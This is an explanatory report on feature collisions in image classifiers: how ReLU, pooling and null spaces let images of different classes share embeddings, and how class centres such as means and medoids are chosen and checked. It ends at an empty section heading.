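# Images from different classes that share an internal embedding with a class centre, and what they show about learned visual invariance

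## Embeddings, class centres and feature collisions

In computer vision, a feature collision is a pair of different images for which a neural network computes the same internal activations, so all its later computation is also the same for both. Researchers study collisions because each one reveals a difference between images that the network ignores. Ignoring a difference is often correct, since a cat is still a cat when it sits further to the left, but it is a fault when only one of the images shows a cat. The cases of most interest pair an image of one class with the centre of another class, which is the point that represents that class in the network's activation space.

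### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list. The usual list for ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes. The classifier receives the image as numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total.

The classifier passes these numbers through a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) from the layer before it, applies an operation and hands on a new vector. Some layers slide small filters across the picture (convolution), some mix information between distant parts of it (attention), and some average over neighbouring positions (pooling). Others apply a simple function to every number separately; a well-known one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If g_1, g_2 and so on stand for the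 operations of the successive layers, then an image x produces at layer k the vector

f_k(x) = g_k( … g_2( g_1(x) ) … )

This vector is the internal embedding of x at layer k. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes networks by the same chain. An embedding is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so the distance between two images at any layer is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries.

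The embedding at the last hidden layer gets its own symbol, h(x), because the class scores come straight from it. Each class c has a vector of weights w_c and an offset b_c, and its score is

s_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c

This is the final linear step. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function then rescales the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Vision transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention, work in much the same way. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes a version in which h(x) is the final value of a "class token", an extra vector that gathers information from all parts of the picture.

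### A point that stands for a class

A class centre is a single point in embedding space that represents a class. It is usually the mean of the embeddings f_k(x) of all the class's training images, but there may be no image, from that class or any other, with exactly that embedding. The medoid avoids this problem because it is the embedding of a real image in the class, chosen to have the smallest total distance to the class's other embeddings. The choice between the two, and the checks that a centre has to pass, need a separate section.

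*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented that when training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly, the last-layer activations of each class draw together until their spread around the class mean is negligible. This tendency is called neural collapse. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that the final linear step comes to choose the class with the nearest mean. An image whose last-layer embedding lies at the cat centre of such a network is therefore classified as "cat". However, neural collapse describes training images in their own classes, and does not establish where a picture of something else may land.

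### Exact and near collisions

Two different images x and y collide exactly at layer k if their embeddings f_k(x) and f_k(y) are equal. They nearly collide if the distance between the embeddings is smaller than a stated threshold. The same definitions apply to an image and a class centre, with the centre replacing f_k(y). An image that lies within the threshold of a centre but is labelled as another class is an off-class match.

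"Feature collision" has an older, narrower meaning in research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants doctored images in a training set. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it for an image that is close to a chosen target in embedding space and also close, pixel by pixel, to a particular image from another class. This report uses the broader sense from Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), who dropped the pixel requirement in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*.

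The same distance between embeddings could be huge in one network and trivial in another, so a threshold means little without a comparison. Shafahi and colleagues stopped their search once two embeddings of 2,048 numbers were less than 3 units apart. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between the embeddings of any two of their 1,800 training images, which were photographs of dogs and fish.

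If two images x and y have exactly the same embedding at layer k, so that f_k(x) = f_k(y), they also have the same embedding at every later layer, because each layer's output depends only on the output of the layer before it. Their final embeddings h(x) and h(y) are therefore equal, and the final linear step gives both images the same class scores and the same prediction. Their embeddings at earlier layers can still differ, so two images that collide at layer 10 can have quite different embeddings at layer 9.

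The argument requires a network that is deterministic in use, as standard classifiers are after training, and that has no path around layer k. Many modern networks have skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so a collision inside the bypassed stretch can disappear where the paths rejoin. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that no later stage receives the raw image or any earlier state except through the state that collides. Rounding in computer arithmetic matters much less. Ozbulak and colleagues gave ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, input patterns that its first layer should in theory map to zero, and the largest activations at the layers they plotted stayed below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

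Cakiroglu and colleagues also test persistence directly, although their collisions occur in the software that shrinks an image before a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about pictures in text) receives it. They built pairs of images that have different correct answers at full size but become identical, bit for bit, once shrunk. The model's decision score was the same for both images in all 18 pairs they scored, and differed in all 18 control pairs without an exact match.

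Two images with nearly the same embedding can still get different predictions, because later layers can enlarge the difference. If three successive layers each multiply it tenfold, a distance of 0.01 becomes 10. The last hidden layer is the only one with a simple safe distance. Suppose class a beats class b by a margin m on image x, and image y has the embedding h(x) + d. If w_a and w_b are the output weight vectors of the two classes, the margin changes by (w_a − w_b) · d, which is at most the length of w_a − w_b times the length of d. So a still beats b as long as d is shorter than m divided by the length of w_a − w_b, and the prediction stays the same if this holds for every other class b. With a margin of 2 and a weight difference of length 0.5, the safe distance is 4. For an earlier layer, one would also need to know how much the layers in between can stretch a difference, and the worst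 case is usually far from the typical one.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, deliberately searched for cases of this stretching. Their method keeps the change to an image small at one stage of the network while changing the response at a later stage as much as possible. They applied it to 77 output units of a ResNet-50, each of which gives the score for one class, and started from the image that excited each unit most. The resulting images lowered the response by 111% on average, to below zero. The pixel changes were not tiny, partly because this copy of the network had been trained to resist small perturbations. The result is relevant to near collisions because it shows that a search can find small changes at one stage that produce large changes at a later one.

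Exact and near collisions support different conclusions. If two images have exactly the same embedding, the later layers cannot tell them apart. When the embeddings are only close, later layers could still separate the images, even if this particular network's layers do not. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that some decision rule perfectly separates any two inputs to the later stages that differ at all, so meeting a similarity threshold cannot prove that the distinguishing information is gone. An off-class match within a threshold is therefore stronger evidence about how a trained network behaves than about what its embedding contains.

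### Invariance, harmless and harmful

A network is invariant at layer k to a change in an image if the change leaves the embedding f_k(x) the same. Two images therefore have an exact collision at layer k if and only if the network is invariant at that layer to the change that turns one into the other.

When a cat in a photograph is shifted a few pixels to the left, the early convolutional layers produce much the same pattern of activations, also shifted. Michaeli and Soudry call this equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output. If a later layer averages over all positions, the embedding from that layer onward is the same as before the shift. This is invariance, and it is harmless here because the label "cat" does not depend on where the cat sits. Since the same network can be equivariant in its early layers and invariant in later ones, anyone claiming invariance has to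 specify the layer.

Real networks reach this ideal only roughly. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a fixed one-pixel shift fooled the networks of the time in about 30% of cases. One cause is that many layers keep only about every second value, so a one-pixel shift changes which values are kept. Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt a vision transformer to remove this effect. After a random whole-pixel shift, the small rebuilt version kept its prediction on 99.2% of ImageNet test images, compared with 83.7% for the original, and the larger one on 99.5%, compared with 91.4%. Training the larger rebuilt version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original. *Lost in Translation* (2024) showed that one-pixel shifts still changed the outputs of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large general-purpose vision models,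 so scale alone had not solved the problem. All these figures measure predictions, which is a lenient test because an embedding can move a good deal before the prediction changes.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to an accuracy of 96.64%. They chose an image of a 7 as the target and adjusted a different image from the set until its activations at the first hidden layer nearly matched the target's. The five images they obtained were clearly not 7s, but the network classified each of 2,000 random blends of them as a 7, with a confidence that rounds to 1.0. This invariance is harmful because the network's response hardly changed when the object did.

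In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguished two kinds of change to an image using an oracle, a judge who knows the right class, such as a person. A change is a nuisance if the oracle's answer stays the same and semantic if it does not. Invariance to a semantic change is excessive invariance. It is hard to avoid because engineers usually train a network to ignore all changes below a certain size, and some small changes are semantic. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested models with a proven guarantee that small perturbations cannot alter their predictions. They found perturbations within the guarantee that changed the class according to human labellers, so the models' unchanged predictions were wrong.

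### Prediction, embedding, appearance and label

Two images can get the same prediction, have the same embedding, look alike or carry the same label, and these four properties are easy to confuse.

Two images with the same embedding must get the same prediction, but images with the same prediction usually have different embeddings, as almost any two correctly classified cats do. Even identical scores for all 1,000 classes do not imply a collision at a hidden layer. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that is invertible through its last layer, so that different images always have different embeddings, and let the classifier use only part of the final embedding. They could then combine the used part of one image's embedding with the unused part of another's and invert the result to get a new image. The new image had exactly the same scores as the first image but looked much more like the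 second.

Whether two images look alike is for people to judge. *MAME* (2026) explains that perception research uses the term "metamers" for stimuli that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. Metamers for a network need not be metamers for a person, and automatic similarity measures can hide this difference. LPIPS, a popular measure, compares the activations of a neural network, and Ozbulak and colleagues point out that it rates an image and its colliding counterpart as the same no matter how heavy the visible distortion. A simple pixel-based measure detected the distortion.

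Annotators can make mistakes, and Cakiroglu and colleagues stress that they judge the full-size image while the model gets a shrunken one. A picture labelled "dog" at the centre of the cat class may be a real failure of the network, but it may also be a mislabelled cat or a photograph of both animals.

### The question in three forms

Can an image of one class have the embedding at the centre of another class? This question has three forms, and answering one seldom answers the others.

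*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that some networks must have collisions. A network with n two-valued inputs and m two-valued outputs has 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2ᵐ possible outputs, so if m is smaller than n, at least two inputs must share an output. The argument does not identify which inputs collide, so it does not prove that any image of a dog must share an embedding with the centre of the cat class. It also does not provide a way to find a colliding pair, which may be hard for some networks.

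Someone with access to the network can try to make an image of one class whose embedding matches the centre of another, for instance by adjusting the pixels of a dog photograph until its embedding reaches the cat centre. An exact match proves that such an image exists, but a camera might never produce it.

Ordinary labelled photographs may already include some whose embeddings match the centre of a different class. Ozbulak and colleagues constructed all of their own collisions, but they expect that collisions can also arise naturally in trained networks, and they leave the frequency of these to future study.

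## Why a network gives different inputs the same embedding

Most image classifiers give some different images the same embedding because several of their standard operations produce the same output for different inputs. A layer may return fewer numbers than it receives, replace negative numbers with zero, cancel certain patterns in its weighted sums, or keep only one number for each neighbourhood of values.

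### Fewer outputs than inputs

A classifier that takes 150,528 pixel values and returns 1,000 scores cannot give every input its own output. Ozbulak and colleagues derive this from Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, which implies that no continuous function maps a space one-to-one into a space with fewer dimensions. A network whose inputs and outputs are the same size can also give different inputs the same output if a layer between them is narrower. Autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, often have such a layer.

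The theorem applies to real-valued inputs, whereas a stored photograph consists of whole numbers from 0 to 255. For stored images, the counting argument for two-valued inputs gives the same conclusion. An image of 150,528 values at 8 bits each takes up 1,204,224 bits, while an embedding of 2,048 numbers at the usual 32 bits each takes up 65,536. But nearly all colliding images look like television static, because randomly chosen pixels almost never form a recognisable picture.

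This count relies on the limited precision of stored embeddings. In exact arithmetic the answer can be different. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common type of language model almost surely gives different prompts different embeddings at the last position, even though some parts of the model are many-to-one. There are finitely many prompts and the weights start as random real numbers, so an exact coincidence has probability zero, and ordinary training does not create one. Billions of comparisons on six language models also found no collisions. The proof needs smooth activation functions, so it does not cover vision networks with ReLU, but it shows that we can't infer that two particular inputs collide just because a network has many-to-one parts.

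### The ReLU function

ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so if a layer computes (3, −5) for one image and (3, −10) for another, the output after ReLU is (3, 0) for both.

Li and colleagues described every input that collides with a chosen target at a ReLU layer. Where a unit's value before the ReLU is positive for the target, a colliding input must produce the same value. Where it is zero or negative, any value of zero or less will do. These conditions define a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope, so any weighted average of two colliding inputs also collides with the target. If the layer receives d numbers and N₊ of its units are positive for the target, the region lies in a flat space of at least d − N₊ dimensions. The first layer of their digit classifier has 784 inputs and 256 units. If 100 units were positive for some digit, that space would have at least 684 dimensions.

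A search over pixel values finds the corners of the region. It holds the positive units at the target's values, makes one of the other units as negative as possible, and keeps the remaining units near zero. Pushing down a different unit leads to a different corner. Because the search penalises deviations without forbidding them, it finds near collisions rather than exact ones.

Li and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on ImageNet with VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier. The network again assigned all 2,000 random blends of a region's corners to the target's class, with confidence from 0.963 to 0.996. The corners were 12% to 24% as far apart as typical pairs of ImageNet images, but the differences between them were mostly too fine for people to notice.

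To get visible differences, they restricted the search to pieces of real photographs. They collected about 37 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels, found the patches most similar to each part of a starting image, and searched only over ways to blend them. Starting from a picture of a church, they reached near collisions with a picture of a cleaver. The network classified all 2,000 blends as cleavers, with a confidence of 0.800, compared with 0.999 for the real cleaver. This kind of collision therefore doesn't require pixel-level noise, although the blended pictures are still artificial.

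A wide enough ReLU layer can avoid collisions altogether. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proved that a ReLU layer always has collisions if it has fewer than twice as many outputs as inputs. Exactly twice as many can be enough if the layer computes each quantity with both signs. For a single input x, for example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together determine x. In very large layers with normally distributed random weights, collisions are almost certain if there are at most 3.3 times as many outputs as inputs, and almost impossible if there are at least 10.5 times as many. These results cover the full range of possible inputs, so a layer that has collisions may still have none within a smaller set of inputs. ReLU itself, for example, loses no information when every number is positive.

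Activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh never map two different numbers to the same value, but they flatten out at the extremes, so large differences there shrink to very small ones and produce near collisions.

### Pooling

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a neighbourhood. In a 2022 preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues point out that lowering the smallest of three values does not change the output, so (2, 5, 9) and (−4, 5, 9) both become 9. Average pooling keeps only the mean, which is the same for (2, 5, 9) and (4, 4, 8) and does not depend on the order of the values.

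The average pooling at the end of ResNet-50 reduces a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each with 2,048 numbers, to a single set of 2,048 numbers. Rearranging the activations on the grid therefore leaves the final embedding unchanged, which is a weakness when the arrangement of parts matters. However, not every rearrangement corresponds to an actual image, because the earlier layers determine which activations can occur together.

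### Linear layers and their null spaces

ReLU has become less common in recent architectures, but every network has trained weights, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for collisions caused by the weights. They define a generic collision as any exact collision at a layer, whatever its cause. In an activation-induced collision, the two inputs' values differ before the activation function but match after it. In a weight-induced collision, the difference between two inputs to a layer becomes zero when multiplied by the layer's weights.

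The null space of a linear layer is the set of input differences that don't affect its output. For example, a unit that adds two numbers returns 7 for both (3, 4) and (4, 3). The difference between these inputs is (1, −1), and adding any multiple of it to an input leaves the sum unchanged.

For the first layer, the proof that collisions exist is short. Suppose the layer takes q numbers and computes p weighted sums, with p smaller than q. The rank of its weight matrix W is the number of independent sums, so it is at most p. By the rank-nullity theorem, the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to q, so the null space has at least q − p dimensions. Pick any nonzero vector φ in it. Then

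W(x + φ) = Wx + Wφ = Wx

so the inputs x and x + φ collide from the first layer onward. Multiplying φ by any number β gives another collision, so there are infinitely many. A layer with at least as many sums as inputs can also have a null space, if some of its sums are redundant.

At a later layer k there is an extra condition. Adding φ to the embedding that reaches the layer does not change the layer's output, but there has to be an image that produces the altered embedding. That is, some x′ must satisfy

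f_{k−1}(x′) = f_{k−1}(x) + φ

which is a non-linear equation and may have no solution. Ozbulak and colleagues note that a solution exists for a small enough multiple of φ if f_{k−1}(x) lies in the interior of the set of embeddings that inputs can produce. This condition often fails. An embedding with a zero in it after a ReLU lies on the edge of that set, because no entry can go below zero. A set of embeddings produced from 150,528 pixel values also has no interior in a space with more dimensions than that. Collisions may still exist in these cases, but the argument does not supply them. The 2022 preprint claimed that collisions were inevitable if any layer's weight matrix had fewer outputs than inputs, and the 2026 version limits the theorem to the first layer.

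The null-space search applies the proof directly. It computes vectors that span the first layer's null space, multiplies one by a chosen strength β and adds it to the image. Using different vectors and strengths in different places can distort one part of the image and leave the rest intact. A large enough β makes the object unrecognisable without changing the network's prediction.

Ozbulak and colleagues also counted null directions (independent vectors in the null space) in 19 models trained to classify images, outline objects or locate them. All 19 had some, and 15 had them in the first layer. In the supplement, they added models trained on images altered to mislead the network, a method called adversarial training. The table gives a selection.

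| Model | Weight matrices with a null space | Null directions in the first layer | Null directions in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 299 | 16,547 |
| VGG-16 | 93% | 0 | 53,357 |
| ResNet-50 | 66% | 84 | 40,701 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 61% | 83 | 40,684 |
| ViT-Base | 36% | 13 | 27,665 |
| ViT-Large | 47% | 0 | 73,780 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 30% | 576 | 7,490 |

The totals in the last column mostly count candidates for collisions, because a null direction at a later layer produces a collision only if changing the image can move that layer's input along it. The first-layer proof does not establish any collisions for VGG-16 or ViT-Large.

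Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that such counts could measure how vulnerable a model is to attack. Their figures give this little support, because ResNet-50 has almost the same count with and without adversarial training. They plan a larger study of the relationship.

### From one patch to a whole image

The first layer of a ResNet applies 64 filters to patches of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Each patch has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, and the filters compute only 64 sums from them, so a patch can change in at least 147 − 64 = 83 independent directions without changing any of the sums. The standard ResNet-50 has 84 such directions, because one of its filters is a linear combination of the others, and the standard version of the smaller ResNet-18 has 90.

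These are directions within a single patch, and the patches overlap because the window moves only two pixels at a time. A change to the image leaves the layer's output unchanged only if the part of the change in every patch lies in the null space. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer turns 150,528 numbers into 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816. The output has more dimensions than the input, so the number of dimensions alone does not imply that the layer loses information about the whole image.

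*Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) makes the same point with a smaller example. A single 3 by 3 filter applied to a 28 by 28 image without padding typically loses 28² − 26² = 108 dimensions. A layer with six such filters loses only the dimensions that all six filters lose, and there are probably none. The convolutional version of Ozbulak and colleagues' proof puts the same null vector in every patch, but does not show that overlapping patches would then have the same values in the pixels they share. The near-zero activations that Ozbulak and colleagues measured in ResNet-50 are therefore evidence of collisions that this proof does not explain.

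Vision transformers do not have this complication, because they cut the image into patches that do not overlap. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports 576 null directions per patch in ViT-Tiny, which reduces the 768 numbers in each patch to 192. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, so this layer discards 112,896 of the image's 150,528 dimensions, or three quarters. ViT-Large computes 1,024 numbers from each patch of the same size and loses nothing at this stage. For ViT-Base, which turns 768 numbers into 768, Liu and colleagues found two null directions, but Ozbulak and colleagues found 13. A layer of this shape need not have any, so the count depends on the trained weights, and probably also on how small a value one treats as zero.

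Liu and colleagues also searched for noise that the later, non-linear part of a transformer nearly ignores. They then trained the network further on images with this noise so that it would ignore more such noise, and it became more robust to both deliberate attacks and natural distortions. Ignoring more directions can thus help, provided that those directions carry no information about the class.

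### What training changes

Training could in principle remove collisions by teaching a network to keep more of the image. Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, tested this with a photograph of a Dalmatian and its embedding at some layer of ResNet-50. He started with random pixels and adjusted them until their embedding matched the photograph's. If only one image has that embedding, a good match should reproduce the photograph.

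Images recovered from the early layers of an untrained network were close to the original, but by the fourth of five stages the dog's spots had disappeared. The mismatch in the embedding was smaller than the change caused by adding slight noise to the original photograph. The layer had over 369,000 outputs for an image of 268,203 numbers, so its width does not explain the missing spots. At the second stage, the recovered image's embedding moved steadily closer to the target while its pixels moved further from the original, which suggests that many images share nearly the same embedding.

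Training on ImageNet made the images from the early layers sharper, even for a Tesla coil, which is not an ImageNet class. Images from the last two stages showed a dog with a different pattern of spots, and a test at the final stage indicated that the embeddings were still not unique. Training on 10,000 images of random noise with arbitrary labels did not sharpen the early layers' images. Badger attributes the sharper images to edge-detecting filters, which networks learn from natural images, and argues that late layers transform an input towards what the network learned during training. If so, late layers could bring an unfamiliar image close to images of a known class. The evidence for this is a small number of pictures from one family of networks, mostly judged by eye.

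Badger also showed that near collisions can be common even where exact ones are impossible. A network of three linear layers, each with as many outputs as inputs, was exactly invertible in high-precision arithmetic. But after a tiny random change to the network's output, the input that maps to the changed output was more than a million times as far from the original input as a slightly noisy copy was. Embeddings that match to within a small threshold may therefore be very weak evidence that two inputs are similar.

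### Reaching the centre of another class

The null-space argument starts from an existing image. If the centre of the cat class is its medoid, adding a null vector to the medoid image gives a second image with exactly the same embedding. The second image shows the same cat with a pattern on top, and it is still a picture of a cat unless the pattern hides the animal. If the centre is instead the mean of the class's embeddings, there may be no image at that point to start from.

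The patterns do not look like objects. Random mixtures of ResNet-50's null vectors look like noise, and repeating a single vector gives an almost uniform tint. Ozbulak and colleagues found no null vector shared by any two of the ResNets they compared, so a pattern made for one would not work on another. Null vectors also have fractional entries, so rounding the altered pixels to whole numbers usually turns an exact collision into a near one.

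Changes in the null space can look like objects when the null space is large enough. Li and Short trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, whose first layer reduces 784 pixels to 32 numbers and so ignores 752 dimensions. They split each image into the part that this layer ignores and the part that it uses, then combined the ignored part of one digit with a faint copy of the used part of another. People see the first digit in the combined image, but the network classifies it as the second with high confidence. If the second digit were the medoid of its class, the combined image would have exactly the same embedding as a dimmed medoid, although nobody would write such an image by hand.

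In ViT-Tiny, a natural photograph of a dog shares a first-layer embedding with one of a cat only if the two agree on 192 numbers in each of 196 patches, or 37,632 in total. There is no reason to expect this of two separately taken photographs. A match is more plausible at later layers, because ReLU, pooling and further weighted sums have removed many more differences by then. The existence proof does not apply to those layers, so only a search through real images can show how close photographs of one class come to the centre of another.

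## How a class centre is chosen and checked

A search for matching images from other classes needs a class centre as its target. The mean embedding of a class can lie far from the embedding of every image in the class. When it does, an image that matches the mean does not share an embedding with any member of the class. Other choices of centre also have weaknesses.

### Candidate centres

Let f(x_1), …, f(x_n) be the embeddings of a class's n images at the chosen layer. Their mean is

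μ = (1/n) · (f(x_1) + … + f(x_n))

The mean of a class's embeddings is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. It takes little computation and uses every image, but because the distances are squared, a few unusual photographs can pull it away from the rest of the class.

Some researchers keep only the direction of the mean. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, divide the mean by its length, which gives μ/‖μ‖. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, scale each embedding to unit length before averaging, so that longer embeddings do not get more weight, and then scale the average. Scaling helps when the embeddings of a class differ mainly in length. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) describes such a case in a two-layer network trained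 on well-separated data, where the last-layer embeddings of a class end up pointing the same way but coincide only after scaling.

The drawback is that embeddings can match perfectly in direction without colliding, as h and 2h do, and these generally get different class scores. Scaling also exaggerates differences between short embeddings. For example, (0, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart, but their directions differ by 45 degrees.

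The medoid is the embedding f(x_i) with the smallest value of

‖f(x_i) − f(x_1)‖ + … + ‖f(x_i) − f(x_n)‖

When an image from another class nearly collides with the medoid, both are real images that a person can compare side by side. A single unusual photograph has little effect on the medoid. Finding the medoid requires the distance between every pair of images in the class, but that is only 844,350 distances for a class of 1,300. Its main weakness is that one photograph, with its own background and lighting, has to represent the whole class.

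The real image nearest the mean is quicker to find, because it minimises ‖f(x_i) − μ‖ and needs only n distances. It is closely related to the medoid. For any image x_i, the total squared distance to the class's embeddings is

n‖f(x_i) − μ‖² + a term that is the same for every i

so the image nearest the mean is what the medoid would be if its definition used squared distances. It therefore shares the mean's sensitivity to outliers. If five embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 30, the mean is 7.8 and the nearest image is at 6, while the medoid is at 2.

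A learned prototype is a vector that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The simplest is w_c, the weight vector for class c in the final linear layer. Under complete neural collapse, w_c is a positive multiple of the class mean, but standard training does not enforce this (*Neural Collapse by Design*, 2026). w_c gives a direction rather than a location, since the class's score keeps rising as an embedding moves further in that direction. Training can instead make the prototype a point in the embedding space, but there may be no image near it, and the prototypes of two classes may end up close together.

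A class can also have several centres. For example, k-means divides the class's embeddings into k groups and uses the mean of each group as a centre. This suits a class with distinct kinds of picture. But someone has to choose k, and every extra centre gives images of other classes another chance to match. If every image is its own centre, an off-class match means only that two images from different classes have similar embeddings.

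### A class with two clusters

Suppose class A has five images with the embeddings (0, 0), (0, 0.2), (0.1, 0.1), (4, 0) and (4, 0.2), which form a cluster of three on the left and a cluster of two on the right. The mean is (1.62, 0.1), in the gap between the clusters. The medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others, is (0.1, 0.1). Its total is 8.09, compared with 8.35 for each of the other two images on the left and 12.11 for each image on the right. The medoid is also the image nearest the mean.

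A class B image with the embedding (1.6, 0.1) would lie 0.02 from the mean of class A but 1.5 from the nearest A image. With a threshold of 0.15, it would match the class centre if the centre is the mean, but not if it is the medoid. The medoid gives the better result here because no A image has an embedding like this one.

A search around the medoid would, however, miss a second B image at (4, 0.1), which is 3.9 from the medoid but only 0.1 from each of the two A images on the right. Giving each cluster its own mean works for both B images.

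| Centre of class A | Position | Distance to B image at (1.6, 0.1) | Distance to B image at (4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.62, 0.1) | 0.02 | 2.38 |
| Medoid | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.50 | 3.90 |
| Nearer of two cluster means | (0.03, 0.1) and (4, 0.1) | 1.57 | 0 |
| For comparison: nearest A image | | 1.50 | 0.10 |

### Which images to average

A mean also depends on which images count as members of the class. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a measure of resistance to deliberate attacks, averages over all images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true labels. The paper's reason is that predicted labels reflect how the network has divided the data.

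Averaging the images that a network assigns to a class makes sense for studying the network's decisions, but it is partly circular in a search for off-class matches. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, the dog's embedding goes into the average and moves the cat centre towards it. If 50 of the 1,000 images assigned to "cat" are dogs, the centre moves 5% of the way from the mean of the other 950 to the mean of the dogs, which makes the dogs look like better matches than they are. *RDI* also describes its vectors as having one entry per class, which in most classifiers would make them class scores rather than an internal embedding.

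Avidan et al. and Gul et al. compute a class centre by averaging over images labelled as that class. This keeps correctly labelled dogs out of the cat centre, but it lets in mislabelled images and cats that the network doesn't recognise, and there can be many of these. Avidan et al. assigned ImageNet images to classes by their dot products with the unit-length class means, using embeddings from the largest DINOv3 model. Of these assignments, 85.5% were correct, so about one image in seven fitted another class's centre better than its own.

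One compromise is to average only the images of a class that the network classifies correctly. This average represents the class as the network recognises it, but it leaves out the hard cases, which makes the class look more compact than it is. For a search, averaging all images labelled as the class is the better default, and a match that disappears when the average is restricted to correctly classified images deserves little weight.

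### Four checks

**The network assigns the centre to its own class.** At the last hidden layer, this check only requires putting the centre through the final linear step. The margin of class c over class b at the mean is

(w_c − w_b) · μ + b_c − b_b

which is exactly the average of the margins of the images that went into the mean. If the network assigns all of those images to class c, it must also assign their mean to class c. A mean over predicted images therefore always passes, and the check is informative only for other kinds of centre.

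The same reasoning applies to the first B image in the example. Its embedding lies inside the rectangle formed by four of the A images, so if these are last-layer embeddings and the network classifies all the A images as A, it must classify this B image as A too. In that case, the B image matches the class mean and is misclassified, even though it doesn't share an embedding with any A image.

At an earlier layer there is no such guarantee, so checking the centre means running the rest of the network from it, which requires the complete embedding. Gul and colleagues average each filter's output over all positions in the picture before computing their centres. This suits their purpose of detecting unfamiliar images, but the next layer can't run on the averages. Two images can also have the same averages but different complete embeddings.

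This check is derived from the definition of the class scores. A common published test works in the opposite direction, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean and counting how often the label is right. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) use it in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*. A high count shows that the centres separate the images well, but not that the network would classify the centres correctly. The two properties are probably closely linked in practice, since Avidan and colleagues report that their centre-based classifier performs much like a trained linear one.

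**Held-out images of the class lie near the centre.** Images used to compute a centre tend to lie closer to it than new ones, so the check should use images left out of the computation. Avidan and colleagues leave each image out of the average when classifying that image.

Published work measures nearness in several ways. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, take the average squared distance from images to their class means and divide it by the average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean. Ben-Shaul and colleagues compare two classes at a time, using

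(V_A + V_B) / (2‖μ_A − μ_B‖²)

where V_A and V_B are the average squared distances of each class's images from its mean. Both measures are zero if every image sits exactly at its class mean.

Avidan and colleagues measure a class's spread as R, the root-mean-square distance from its images' embeddings to their mean, divided by the length of that mean. For the largest DINOv3 model, R ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 across the ImageNet classes and averaged 1.5. On this scale, an all-zero embedding is at a distance of exactly 1 from any class mean, which is closer than a typical image of an average class. Few images are therefore close to their class mean in absolute terms, so the useful comparison is with images of other classes.

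**Resampling the images hardly moves the centre when the sample is large.** A mean computed from n randomly chosen images typically differs from the true mean by about R/√n times the centre's length. With R = 1.5, that is 0.04 times the length for 1,300 images but 0.47 times for 10. This fits the remark by Avidan and colleagues that computing the centres from different data has a negligible effect when samples are large.

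A medoid can stay the same under most changes to the set of images but move far under others. In the five-image example, removing any one image other than the medoid leaves the medoid unchanged. If the medoid itself is removed, the remaining four images tie as the new medoid, and two of them are 3.9 away from the original.

**Some real image of the class produces roughly that embedding.** A simple way to check this, again based on reasoning, is to see whether any image of the class would itself count as a match with the centre. The medoid and the image nearest the mean pass automatically. The mean of class A fails because the nearest A image is 1.52 away and the threshold is 0.15.

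The other checks can easily miss this problem. The mean of class A passes the first check if the network classifies the A images correctly. Its radius R is 1.2, which would be ordinary for an ImageNet class in DINOv3. With only five images, the mean would move a good deal under resampling, but with 1,300 images split between the clusters in the same proportions, it would barely move and would still lie in the gap.

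Even a class with a single cluster can fail the real-image check, because embeddings have so many dimensions. Suppose the images of a class vary independently in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Almost all of them lie about 10 units from the mean, give or take 0.7, and even the closest of 1,300 images would probably be more than 7 units away. An image of another class that landed very near the mean would be closer to it than any image of the class itself. Using real images as targets, and reporting a match with such a mean separately, would be safer.

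### Neural collapse on training and test images

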